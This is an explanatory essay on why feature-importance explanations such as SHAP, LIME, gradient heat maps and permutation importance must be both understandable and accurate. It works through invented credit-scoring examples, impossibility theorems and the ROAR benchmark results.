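# Why feature-importance explanations must be both understandable and accurate in healthcare, automated driving and credit scoring

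## What a feature-importance explanation is and why it must be both understandable and accurate

A feature-importance explanation is a set of scores that show how much each input contributed to a predictive model's output. The model may estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital, classify an object in front of a car or score a loan application. Its inputs, called features, may be laboratory values, pixels or items in a credit file. People want these scores because many modern models combine thousands or millions of numbers in ways that nobody can follow by reading them. A doctor, an engineer or a refused borrower often has to act on the output and would like to know which inputs influenced it.

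A local explanation covers one case, such as one applicant's score, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all its cases. They can differ because a feature that matters a great deal on average may hardly matter for a particular person. Both kinds describe how the model behaves, not how the world works. If a lender's model relies heavily on postcode, a correct explanation ranks postcode near the top, whether or not where someone lives makes them a worse borrower. The explanation also doesn't carry over to other models. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) point out in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* that two models can predict almost equally well while relying on entirely different features.

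An interpretable model, such as a short scoring table, needs no separate explanation because a person can read how it works. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes such models as constrained in form so that they are useful to a reader. For example, a model may have few features, since people can hold only about seven items in mind at once, or its risk estimate may only rise with age. For models that nobody can read, software can compute post hoc explanations after training, often without access to the model's internals, by feeding the model altered inputs and recording its outputs.

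### A credit score taken apart

Suppose a lender scores applicants by this formula (all the numbers are invented):

score = 0.5 × income in thousands − 2 × missed payments − 0.4 × card utilisation in per cent

Card utilisation is the share of a credit card's limit that the holder has drawn. One applicant earns 40,000, has missed one payment and has drawn 80% of her limit. On average, applicants earn 60,000, have missed 0.5 payments and have drawn 30%. Her score is −14, which is 31 points below the average of 17. Multiplying each feature's weight by the difference between her value and the average shows how much that feature contributes to the 31-point gap.

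| Feature | Applicant | Average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 60 | 0.5 | −10 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| Card utilisation (%) | 80 | 30 | −0.4 | −20 |
| Total | | | | −31 |

Utilisation is the main reason, accounting for about two thirds of the gap. Missed payments have the largest weight in the formula but the smallest contribution, because her number of missed payments is close to average. A weight also depends on units. If the lender recorded income in single dollars, its weight would drop to 0.0005, but its contribution would still be −10.

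The contributions depend on the baseline, the reference point they are measured against, which here is the average applicant. If she is instead compared with someone who earns 90,000, has missed no payments and has drawn 60% of the limit, her contributions become −25, −2 and −8, and income is now the main reason. Both lists are correct, but they describe different comparisons, and the reader can't tell which one a list describes unless it states the baseline.

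Anyone can check these explanations by reading the formula. When a model is made of a thousand decision trees, this kind of check is impossible, and the reader has to trust the explanation method.

### How four common methods work

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which shares a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a joint payoff among players. The calculation starts from the average prediction, the one to make about somebody of whom nothing is known. It then reveals the person's features one at a time and records how far the prediction moves at each step. In most models the order of revealing matters. Take a model that adds ten points only for applicants with both a steady job and a clean record, and treat anything not yet revealed as absent. Reveal the job first and it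 adds nothing, while the record then adds ten; reveal the record first and the job gets the ten. SHAP averages over all possible orders, which gives each feature five. In symbols, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where F is the set of all features, S runs over every subset that leaves out i, and f(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For a linear model with independent features, all this shrinks to weight × (value − average), the sum in the table above. With thirty features there are already more than a billion subsets, so in practice the software samples or takes shortcuts.

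SHAP contributions always add up to the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for the case being explained. Lundberg and Lee call this property "local accuracy", but it is weaker than the accuracy discussed here. A list that wrongly gave −20 to missed payments and −1 to utilisation would also add up to −31.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), breaks a case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It makes many copies of the case, each with a random selection of parts missing, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original and allowing only a handful of parts to have a coefficient. Those coefficients are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and the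 doctor sees a short list in which sneezing and headache count for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. LIME looks for the explanation with the smallest sum of two penalties, one for departing from the model's behaviour near the case and one for complexity. The formula therefore trades accuracy against readability, and somebody has to choose the balance. The choice of parts also limits what LIME can explain. If a model labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone, no list of present and absent patches can show that.

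Gradient heat maps are the usual choice for images. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear formula approximates it near any one image. The formula's weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel, and a single backward pass through the network computes them all. The map is bright where a small change in the pixel would change the score most. Such maps tend to be noisy (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). A popular alternative, Grad-CAM, uses a late layer of the network, where the units respond to larger patterns, and produces a coarser but less speckled map.

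A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each feature, not how much each feature contributed to it. In the credit formula, the gradient consists of the weights 0.5, −2 and −0.4, so it is the same for every applicant. Ranking features by gradient would put missed payments first even for the woman whose utilisation lowered her score by 20 points. That ranking would correctly show that one more missed payment hurts her score more than one more percentage point of utilisation, but it wouldn't explain why she scored −14.

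Permutation importance is a global measure, so it does not explain the prediction for an individual applicant. The analyst shuffles one column of the data, such as credit utilisation, so that each applicant gets somebody else's value, and measures how much worse the model predicts. Leo Breiman introduced the idea in 2001 for random forests, which are collections of decision trees. Fisher and colleagues define it as the model's average error after shuffling divided by its error before. A value of 2 means that shuffling the feature doubles the error, and 1 means that the model does not rely on it. The method requires the true outcomes.

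So four standard methods compute four different quantities. People have to decide what an explanation is supposed to describe before they can judge whether it is accurate.

### Meaningful and accurate as separate requirements

The statement linking importance scores to healthcare, driving and credit comes from *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, a short workshop paper by Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), then at Google Brain. They wrote that people often require a correct estimate before they choose to use a model in "sensitive domains like healthcare, autonomous vehicles and credit scoring", and that an incorrect explanation there "may have intolerable costs on human welfare". The passage does not explain how a wrong explanation would lead to harm, as the paper is mainly about how to measure whether an estimate is correct.

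Hooker and colleagues studied explanations of image classifiers. An image can easily have a quarter of a million pixels, each of them a feature, and nobody knows any pixel's true importance, so an explanation can't be checked against a known answer. Other researchers had often compared methods by showing people heat maps and asking, in effect, whether the maps made sense to someone classifying the same image. Hooker and colleagues separate that question from whether a map reflects what the network learned. They test only the map's accuracy, by deleting the pixels with the highest scores and retraining the network. The later conference version, *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019), reported that many popular methods did no better than a random ranking. It is right to separate the two questions, because viewers who approve of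 a heat map have compared it with where they would look themselves. A map that marks the bird in a photograph will look right to them even if the network's output depended on the branch.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also distinguishes between whether an explanation is understandable and whether it is accurate. Its report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) sets four requirements for a system that has to be explainable. The system should supply some explanation. The intended reader should understand that explanation ("meaningful"). The explanation should correctly reflect the reason for the output or the process behind it ("explanation accuracy"). And the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and with enough confidence in its output. The report separates explanation accuracy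 from decision accuracy, which is whether the output itself is right. An explanation can give the wrong reason for a correct output, or it can show exactly why the model produced a wrong one, which is the most useful case for an engineer.

Phillips and colleagues expect a tension between making an explanation meaningful and making it accurate. For example, a professor of neuroscience gives a colleague every detail of a finding but gives an undergraduate the gist. The weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" works because it is short, but by some measures they would not count it as highly accurate, since it omits why the forecasters issued it. This seems to treat leaving things out and getting them wrong as the same fault. A credit applicant who is told only about her utilisation misses 11 of the 31 points but still does the most useful thing, whereas telling her only about the missed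 payment would mislead her about what to do. A brief explanation is less complete but can still be correct, at least where one or two features account for most of the gap. Where many features interact, a short and correct list may not exist.

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) use a third vocabulary. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning process and plausible if it convinces people. Faithful means the same as accurate. Plausible is easily confused with meaningful, but a plausible explanation only has to look right, while a meaningful one has to be something its reader can understand and use.

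An explanation can be accurate even when the reasons it gives are implausible. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out messages correctly. When they used LIME to explain its predictions, the main reasons included words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the message headers. Someone who selected explanations for plausibility would have rejected this one, even though it was clear to readers and exposed a flaw that the high test score had hidden.

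Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They add that a model's makers may call it interpretable when it is not, so such claims need the same tests as post hoc methods.

### From a wrong explanation to a harmed person

The steps missing from the 2018 passage might be as follows. The model's output feeds a decision that affects someone's welfare. Someone also acts on the explanation. For example, a doctor overrides the model, a refused applicant contests the refusal or improves her finances, an engineer changes the software, or an auditor approves or blocks it. What that person does depends on the content of the explanation, and the wrong action is harmful. If all this holds, an inaccurate explanation does harm by leading someone to take the wrong action.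 An explanation that nobody understands does no good because nobody acts on it.

The argument does not apply where one of these conditions fails. Nobody's welfare depends on knowing why a website recommended a film, and Phillips and colleagues accept that not every AI system needs an explanation. Engineers and investigators act on explanations of driving software days or months later, since nobody reads a heat map in the second before a collision. An error in an explanation then affects the public by leaving a fault in the fleet. In American credit, the applicant acts on the explanation and is legally entitled to a statement of reasons. In a hospital, the person who acts is usually the doctor at the bedside, who has less time than any of the others.

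The weakest condition is that the action depends on the content. Jacovi and Goldberg give a good counterexample, although they devised it for another purpose. In their example, a model highlights words in a text as the reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the model works, yet users make better decisions with them, because they trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and doubt the others. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that better decisions by users are no evidence that an explanation is faithful. The example also shows that an inaccurate explanation can help users.

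However, it only helps the user know when to doubt the answer, not what is wrong with it, and a plain confidence score would have done the same without the false claims. An engineer who used those highlights to fix the model would waste time on commas. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists five uses of explanation between people: learning from the explainer, checking that the explainer has understood, correcting the explainer, assigning blame, and persuading. False content undermines all of these except persuasion, which can work as well with a false reason as with a true one. The paper concludes that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue. A narrower consequence matters here, which is that accuracy is indispensable when someone uses an explanation to repair, contest, correct or audit, and less so when a doctor only wants to know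 whether to look twice.

The harm from an inaccurate explanation also varies a great deal. Phillips and colleagues describe an examiner who compares two photographs of faces using software that marks the useful parts. Accurate marks improve the comparison, but inaccurate ones can lead to a wrong decision, which may be hard to undo in a criminal case. A borrower who fixes the wrong problem because of an inaccurate explanation loses some months but can apply again.

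### Four combinations

An explanation that is both understandable and accurate can show people how to get a better result. For example, a credit applicant learns that card utilisation lowered her score the most, pays her balance down from 80% to 30% of her limit, and gains 20 points.

An explanation can be accurate and still mean nothing to its reader. A lender whose model has a thousand features could send a loan applicant all thousand contributions, every one correct. Ribeiro and colleagues note that when hundreds or thousands of features matter, no user can reasonably be expected to understand the prediction, even if every weight can be inspected. Phillips and colleagues see a similar risk that people will ignore such an explanation or fail to recognise it as one. Rudin shows heat maps for one photograph that look essentially the same whether the label is "Siberian husky" or "transverse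 flute". The maps may correctly show which region the network used, but the viewer still doesn't know what it did with that region. In all these cases, people lose the benefit the explanation might have had.

An explanation that is understandable but inaccurate is worse, because people act on it. The applicant hears that the missed payment decided her case. She understands this, never misses another payment, and gains only 2 points, while her card balance stays at 80% of its limit. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge reads it next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes it for the model's real reasoning.

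Rudin believes something close to this has happened with COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race still had weight after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin objects that an imitation can reproduce a model's outputs using different features. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, and COMPAS appears not to be linear, so race may have served only as a stand-in for them in ProPublica's model. Fisher and colleagues, also without access to the formula, estimated that race, sex and their proxies are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This doesn't clear COMPAS of bias, since a factor can matter without being dominant. But an auditor who relied on the imitation alone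 would be accusing the company of using a mechanism he had not observed.

Last, an explanation can be neither understandable nor accurate. For example, it might scatter bright dots across a chest X-ray and rank the pixels by importance no better than chance. The radiologist can't make sense of the dots and goes back to the X-ray, so little harm follows. But if a designer smooths the dots into a neat patch over one lung without improving the ranking, the explanation becomes harmful, because it is now easy to understand but still inaccurate.

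### What persuasiveness does to the price of error

A small calculation makes this more exact. The numbers are again invented. Let acting on a right explanation bring a benefit of 10 and acting on a wrong one a cost of 50, both compared with having no explanation. Then, for each explanation that readers receive,

net value = P(right) × P(reader acts) × benefit − P(wrong) × P(reader acts) × cost

| Explanations that are right | Readers who act | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Net value |
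|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 4.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| 80% | 90% | 7.2 | 9.0 | −1.8 |
| 95% | 50% | 4.75 | 1.25 | +3.5 |
| 95% | 90% | 8.55 | 2.25 | +6.3 |

When 80% of the explanations are right, making them more convincing increases the loss from 1 to 1.8. When 95% are right, the same increase in persuasiveness adds 2.8 to the gain. The share of readers who act multiplies both halves of the formula, so it changes the size of the result, but only accuracy and the stakes determine whether it is a gain or a loss. The break-even point is cost ÷ (benefit + cost), here 50 ÷ 60, or 83.3% right. Below that, better design, clearer wording and more trust from users all increase the loss because they lead more readers to act.

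The formula also gives the accuracy an explanation needs, which rises with the stakes. If a wrong action does as much harm as a right one does good, explanations need to be right only half the time. If it does twenty times as much harm, they need to be right 95.2% of the time. Rudin writes that nobody can trust the explanations of a model that explains wrongly 10% of the time. By this formula, she is right when a wrong action does more than nine times as much harm as a right one does good, which is easy to imagine for a cancer diagnosis but rather hard to imagine for a store card. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends interpretable models instead of post hoc explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg accept some inaccuracy, since they argue that any explanation simpler than its model loses something. They say researchers should stop asking whether a method is faithful and work out when it is faithful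 enough, for which models and for which kinds of input.

The calculation assumes that readers act on right and wrong explanations equally often, a simplification that could make the net value look too high or too low. With 80% of explanations still right, readers who recognize most of the wrong ones might act on 90% of the right explanations and only 30% of the wrong ones, for a net value of 7.2 − 3.0 = +4.2. If the true reasons look odd and the false ones look natural, readers might instead act on 50% of the right explanations and 90% of the wrong ones, for a net value of 4.0 − 9.0 = −5.

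Ribeiro and colleagues hope that a doctor can use her medical knowledge to accept or reject a prediction after seeing the reasons for it. Her knowledge lets her filter out implausible explanations, but this removes inaccurate ones only to the extent that the model uses the evidence a doctor would use. In the newsgroup example, the explanation looked odd but was informative because the model did not use the evidence a person would.

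The formula also requires the share of explanations that are right, which is the hardest number to obtain because nobody can directly observe the reasons for a complex model's output. Researchers use indirect tests instead, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem because the tests rest on different assumptions and their results can change from one task or model to the next.

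## What mathematics can and cannot guarantee about feature importance

Nobody can directly observe a complex model's reasons, so researchers might try to prove that an explanation method is accurate. They would have to define importance exactly and then show that the method always computes it. The definition is the hard part, because "how important is this feature?" can mean at least three things.

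Feature importance can mean which features the model uses. If a lender's formula contains income but not postcode, only income of the two is important in this sense. It can also mean which features predict the outcome in the data. Postcode may predict default quite well, even if the lender's formula leaves it out, because people with similar incomes tend to live near each other. Or it can mean which features would change the output if they were changed. The model described earlier adds ten points only for applicants with both a steady job and a clean record. It uses both features, but an applicant who has neither gains nothing by finding a job.

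All three questions have correct answers, and different people need different answers. An engineer debugging a model needs to know which features it uses, a medical researcher wants to learn about the disease, and an applicant refused credit wants to know how to get a different result next time.

### How SHAP fills in a missing feature

SHAP reveals the features in every possible order, records how far each one moves the expected output, and averages the results. The formula in the previous section writes the expected output as f(S), where S is the set of features already known. Most models can't run with a feature missing, so the software has to fill in values for the features it treats as unknown, which it can do in two ways. The marginal method draws those values from the whole population, regardless of the person's known features. The conditional method draws them from people who share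 the known values. If a patient is 190 cm tall and her weight is treated as unknown, the marginal method uses weights from everyone, while the conditional method uses only the weights of people who are 190 cm tall. The two methods agree when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional method but used the marginal one as an approximation in practice, so "SHAP" can now refer to either.

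### One model with two different explanations

For example, a model could return its first feature, f = x1, without using x2. Both features follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so people with a given x2 have an average x1 of 0.8 times that value. The case to explain has x1 = 1 and x2 = 2. The model's output for this case is 1 and its average output is 0, so the two features' scores have to add up to 1.

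| Known features | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With the marginal method, revealing x1 raises the expected output by 1 whether it is revealed first or second, and revealing x2 never changes it, so x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0.

With the conditional method, the order matters. If x1 comes first, it adds 1 and x2 then adds nothing. If x2 comes first, it raises the expected output to 1.6, because someone with such a high x2 probably has a high x1 too. Revealing x1 then brings the expectation back down to 1, a change of −0.6. The averages are

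x1: (1 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.2

x2: (0 + 1.6) / 2 = 0.8

A feature that the model never uses gets a score four times as high as the only feature it does use. If x2 were 3 instead of 2, the score for x1 would be −0.2, although the output would still be 1.

The conditional scores of 0.2 and 0.8 correctly measure how much each value would help somebody guess the output, but they are wrong as an account of what the model uses. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) contrasts a model's dependence on the information in a feature with its algebraic dependence on that feature.

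The conditional scores also depend on which features the analyst lists. If she leaves out x2, x1 gets the full 1. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index (BMI), which the model did not contain, to the list of features to explain, it received importance and the other features' scores shrank. They suggest this could help detect bias, since a model may rely on a forbidden feature through others that correlate with it. They add that an ordinary correlation analysis could also find these correlated features.

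### Explanations based on impossible cases

The marginal method has the opposite fault, because it runs the model on combinations that rarely or never occur. In the example, it keeps x2 at 2 and draws x1 from the whole population. About 16% of those draws are below −1, but among real cases with x2 = 2, fewer than one in 100,000 has an x1 that low. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, make the same criticism of permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and so breaks its link to the other features. They point out that if a model includes both sex and pregnancy, the method runs the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

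Permuting a feature that is correlated with others can create combinations of values that don't occur in the data. This is harmless for a linear model such as f = x1 because the same formula applies everywhere. Hooker and Mentch prove that permutation importance in a linear model depends only on a feature's weight and its own spread, so correlation with other features can't distort it. A more flexible model has learned nothing about regions without data and may return almost anything there.

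Suppose, for example, that a model returns x1 when x1 and x2 differ by no more than 3 and returns 10 otherwise. With a correlation of 0.8, the two features differ by more than 3 in only about two cases in a million, so in use hardly anybody could tell this model from f = x1. For the case x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, however, the marginal scores are 0.19 and 0.81, compared with 1 and 0 for f = x1. These scores are technically correct, since the model does use x2, but the credit for x2 comes from outputs that almost no real case would produce. Trained models are rarely this contrived, though correlated features did look too important in Hooker and Mentch's simulations with random forests and neural networks.

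### Choosing a method for a purpose

Some researchers have called the existence of two versions of Shapley values an irreconcilable problem. Chen and colleagues, who include Lundberg and Lee, reply that the right version depends on the purpose. They recommend the marginal version for explaining a particular model and the conditional version for learning about the world.

They tested this on two problems. For loans, they trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by score, and then set the top features to their averages one by one. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result is almost true by definition, because in a linear model the marginal score is the amount the output changes when the feature is set to its average. The data also included features that a real applicant can't change, such as age.

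The experiment for the other problem used data on 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response, which was the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did. The model was a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest, so the marginal ranking accurately reflected the model but missed genes that affected the response. An elastic net spreads its weights across correlated features, and using one spread the marginal scores too. An analyst who wants to learn about the world can therefore change the model instead of the explanation method.

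The disagreement has continued. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley values, warns that marginal scores can mislead when features depend strongly on each other. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) supports using both kinds of score, but says marginal scores are much simpler to estimate and better for debugging, since they can show whether a model uses BMI or weight. Computing conditional scores requires estimating how every combination of known features predicts the rest. Chen and colleagues assumed for this that the features follow a normal distribution, and where that assumption fails, the conditional scores may be wrong too.

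Even a perfect estimate of feature importance can mislead a reader who wants to learn about a disease. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, imagine that smoking causes cancer and also makes people chew gum, while doctors recommend gum for earache. A researcher without data on smoking trains a model to predict cancer from gum chewing and earaches. Earaches have nothing to do with cancer, but using them improves the predictions, because a gum chewer without an earache is more likely to be a smoker. A reader who took the scores as causes might conclude that earaches protect against cancer. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features suppressor variables and lists marginal SHAP, conditional SHAP and LIME among the methods that give them importance.

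The argument from purpose helps an analyst who picks the method herself, but it is less useful to a doctor who receives a chart labelled "SHAP" and can't tell what it measures.

### Scores that add up but don't show direction

SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the case, are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. It is linear if the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the two models' scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that scores with these two properties can't be guaranteed to show how the output would respond to a change in a feature, which many readers want to know.

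Even with a single feature, a complete method can give identical explanations for two models that respond in opposite ways to a change in that feature. Suppose two models calculate a patient's risk score only from the level of a drug in her blood, scaled so that levels in the population are spread evenly between −1 and 1 (the numbers are invented). In model A, the risk score equals the level. In model B, it is 1 + 3 × level up to a level of zero and 1 − level above zero. Both models have an average output of 0, and both give 0.5 for a patient whose level is 0.5. Measured against that average, any complete method has to give the drug level a score of 0.5 in both. But a slightly higher dose would raise her predicted risk in model A and lower it in model B, so her doctor can't tell from the score how changing the dose would affect the prediction.

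The theorem extends this to models with many features. It covers every method that is both complete and linear, and it assumes that the model may be any member of a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. Under this assumption, no rule for inferring from the scores how the output behaves around the case can guarantee better results than random guessing.

The result doesn't apply to simple classes such as linear models. In the credit formula from the previous section, utilisation contributed −20 because it was 50 percentage points above average. Dividing −20 by 50 gives the weight, −0.4, which shows exactly how paying down the card would change the score. The plain gradient isn't complete, but it gives the right direction for very small changes in any smooth model.

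For larger changes, the user can define a specific question and answer it by running the model. To find out how a drug level of 0.6 would change the prediction, she runs the model at 0.6. If she wants to know about a range of changes to several features, she can run the model on a large sample of them. However, this answers only the question she defined and doesn't give her a general list of important features.

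### When a relevant feature scores zero

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features guarantees the output if fixing their values keeps the output the same, whatever values the other features take. Such a set is minimal if every feature in it is needed for the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set and irrelevant otherwise.

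One of their examples has four yes/no features. The output is 1 if features 1 and 2 are on, if 1 and 3 are on and 4 is off, or if 2, 3 and 4 are all on. In the case to explain, 1 and 2 are off and 3 and 4 are on, so the output is 0. Two minimal sets of features, {1, 2} and {2, 4}, are each enough to guarantee this output, and feature 3 is in neither. The scores below assume that all sixteen combinations of feature values are equally likely.

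| Feature | In a minimal set? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | −0.125 |
| 2 | Yes | −0.333 |
| 3 | No | +0.083 |
| 4 | Yes | 0 |

The irrelevant feature gets some credit, while feature 4, which is relevant, scores zero. Knowing feature 4's value raises the expected output in some orders and lowers it in others, and these effects cancel. The features are independent here, so choosing between the marginal and conditional methods wouldn't help. The zero could mislead someone who wants to change the output to 1. She could switch feature 2 on, or switch feature 1 on and feature 4 off, but she couldn't tell from the scores that feature 4 matters.

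Huang and Marques-Silva prove that functions with such faults exist for any number of features above two or three. They go too far in treating this as decisive against Shapley values, because feature 3 is irrelevant only in their sense. If feature 2 were on, switching feature 3 off would change the output from 1 to 0. A Shapley value averages over such situations, while the logical definition concerns what guarantees the present output. Chen and colleagues argued before this criticism that the method should suit the purpose, and their argument applies here too. It is still a mistake to take a score of zero to mean that a feature can safely be ignored.

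The critics have since changed their position somewhat. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) acknowledges two objections to the early examples, that they might be rare and that they treat class labels as numbers, and tries to answer both. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *On Correcting SHAP Scores*, attribute the problem to the choice of f(S), not to Shapley's rule for sharing credit, and propose replacements. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that Shapley values still have a place in explanation if the scores are redefined. But Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, still call SHAP a prime example of a method that provably lacks rigour and recommend logic-based methods for high-stakes uses.

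### Correlated features and competing models

Other proofs concern features that carry the same information. Harel and colleagues start from three reasonable requirements. A feature that the model doesn't use should score zero. If a model predicts perfectly, its scores should match the importance of the features in the data. And if the features determine the outcome, at least one of them should have a nonzero score.

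Suppose that height alone determines an outcome and that the data give it twice, in centimetres and in inches. One model uses only the centimetres, another only the inches, and both predict perfectly. In each model, the unused feature scores zero. Since both models' scores have to match the scores for the data, both features must score zero in the data, even though height determines the outcome. The three demands therefore can't all hold. Conditional SHAP avoids the contradiction by giving credit to unused features, as it did with x2.

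Harel and colleagues also prove that local and global importance can conflict. People would expect a feature's global importance to be the average of its local scores. Shapley values can meet this expectation because their formula only adds and averages. Marginal contribution importance, which credits a feature with the largest improvement it brings to any set of other features, can't always meet it, because a feature's largest average improvement may be smaller than the average of its largest improvements.

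*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint from May 2026, proves that when two features are nearly interchangeable, no ranking can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, which here means that it puts every pair of features in order. The four-line proof uses the fact that equally good models can rely on the two features in opposite orders. If a lender or hospital retrains its model and the order reverses, a faithful ranking has to change, but a stable one cannot. The only way to avoid this conflict is to rank the two features as tied, which makes the ranking incomplete. The researchers verified the central proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments.

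The paper proposes training 25 or more models and averaging the scores, which makes the ranking stable and shows interchangeable features as tied. In its survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that changed with retraining. It describes a credit model whose main reason for a refusal switches between income and debt-to-income ratio depending on the random seed, and calls the reason a coin flip. But if the retrained model relies on a different feature, an accurate explanation should change. A refused applicant needs to know about the model that scored her, and an average over 25 other models may give her the wrong reason. The theorem is a more serious problem for a researcher who trains one model and reports its ranking as a discovery about the disease.

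Scoring groups of features can avoid some of these difficulties. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on some extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups can succeed. If the applicant without a steady job or a clean record sees a score of five for each, she may think that getting a job would earn her half the points, when it would earn her none. A score of ten for the pair, with a note that she needs both, would be correct and still short enough to read.

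### From what can go wrong to how often it does

These theorems rule out guarantees, but they don't measure how often explanations are wrong in use, which is needed to judge whether explanations do more good than harm. Huang and Marques-Silva show that misleading functions exist at every size, but don't establish how common they are among the models that hospitals and banks train. Bilodeau and colleagues show that no rule for interpreting the scores works for some models in a rich class, though a particular network may not be one of them. However, their experiments produced results close to guessing, so the worst case isn't limited to invented functions. The 68% that Caraker and colleagues report measures how often rankings change between models, and each ranking can be accurate for its own model.

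The proofs leave the burden of evidence on anyone who claims that a method's scores show which way a patient's risk would move if an input changed. Satisfying the Shapley axioms does not support that claim. Whoever makes it has to test it on the model in question, most simply by changing the input and running the model again.

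## Computer experiments that measure the accuracy of explanations

Researchers who want to measure how often explanations are wrong usually don't know what actually matters to the network. As Hooker and colleagues observed, anyone who knew would have no need to estimate it. Researchers therefore use substitutes for the truth. Some delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the network's performance drops. Others scramble the network and check whether the explanation changes, plant a feature that the network can't do without, or generate data from a formula they wrote. Several well-known results depend heavily on which substitute the researchers chose.

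### Deleting the top-ranked pixels

The test that Hooker and colleagues devised, ROAR (short for RemOve And Retrain), works on image classifiers and has four steps:

1. An explanation method ranks the pixels of every image in a dataset by importance.
2. The researchers replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with an average colour.
3. They train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
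4. They measure the new network's predictive accuracy on the altered test images.

Removing important pixels should reduce predictive accuracy more than removing unimportant ones, so lower predictive accuracy after removal counts as a better result for the explanation method.

The researchers tested 18 methods and variants on three collections of photographs: ImageNet (about 1.28 million training images of all kinds of objects), Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). For each condition, they trained five copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, and averaged the results. For comparison, they ranked pixels at random and with a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector. Neither ranking uses any information from the network, so a useful explanation method should easily beat both.

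Three common methods did worse than the random ranking on all three datasets and at every share of deleted pixels. These were the gradient heat map, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Networks that had lost the pixels these methods ranked as most important classified more images correctly than networks that had lost random pixels. The edge detector did at least as well as these three methods.

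The team then tried methods that combine several maps of the same image. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image 15 times, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages them. People often prefer the result because it looks cleaner, but it still did worse than the random ranking. Two similar methods did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so the two methods compute nearly the same thing when the average gradient is close to zero. On Food 101, when the 90% of pixels ranked highest by either method, applied to gradients, were removed, networks classified only about 10% or 11% of the dishes correctly. They classified about 70% correctly when the pixels were ranked by plain gradients or ordinary SmoothGrad.

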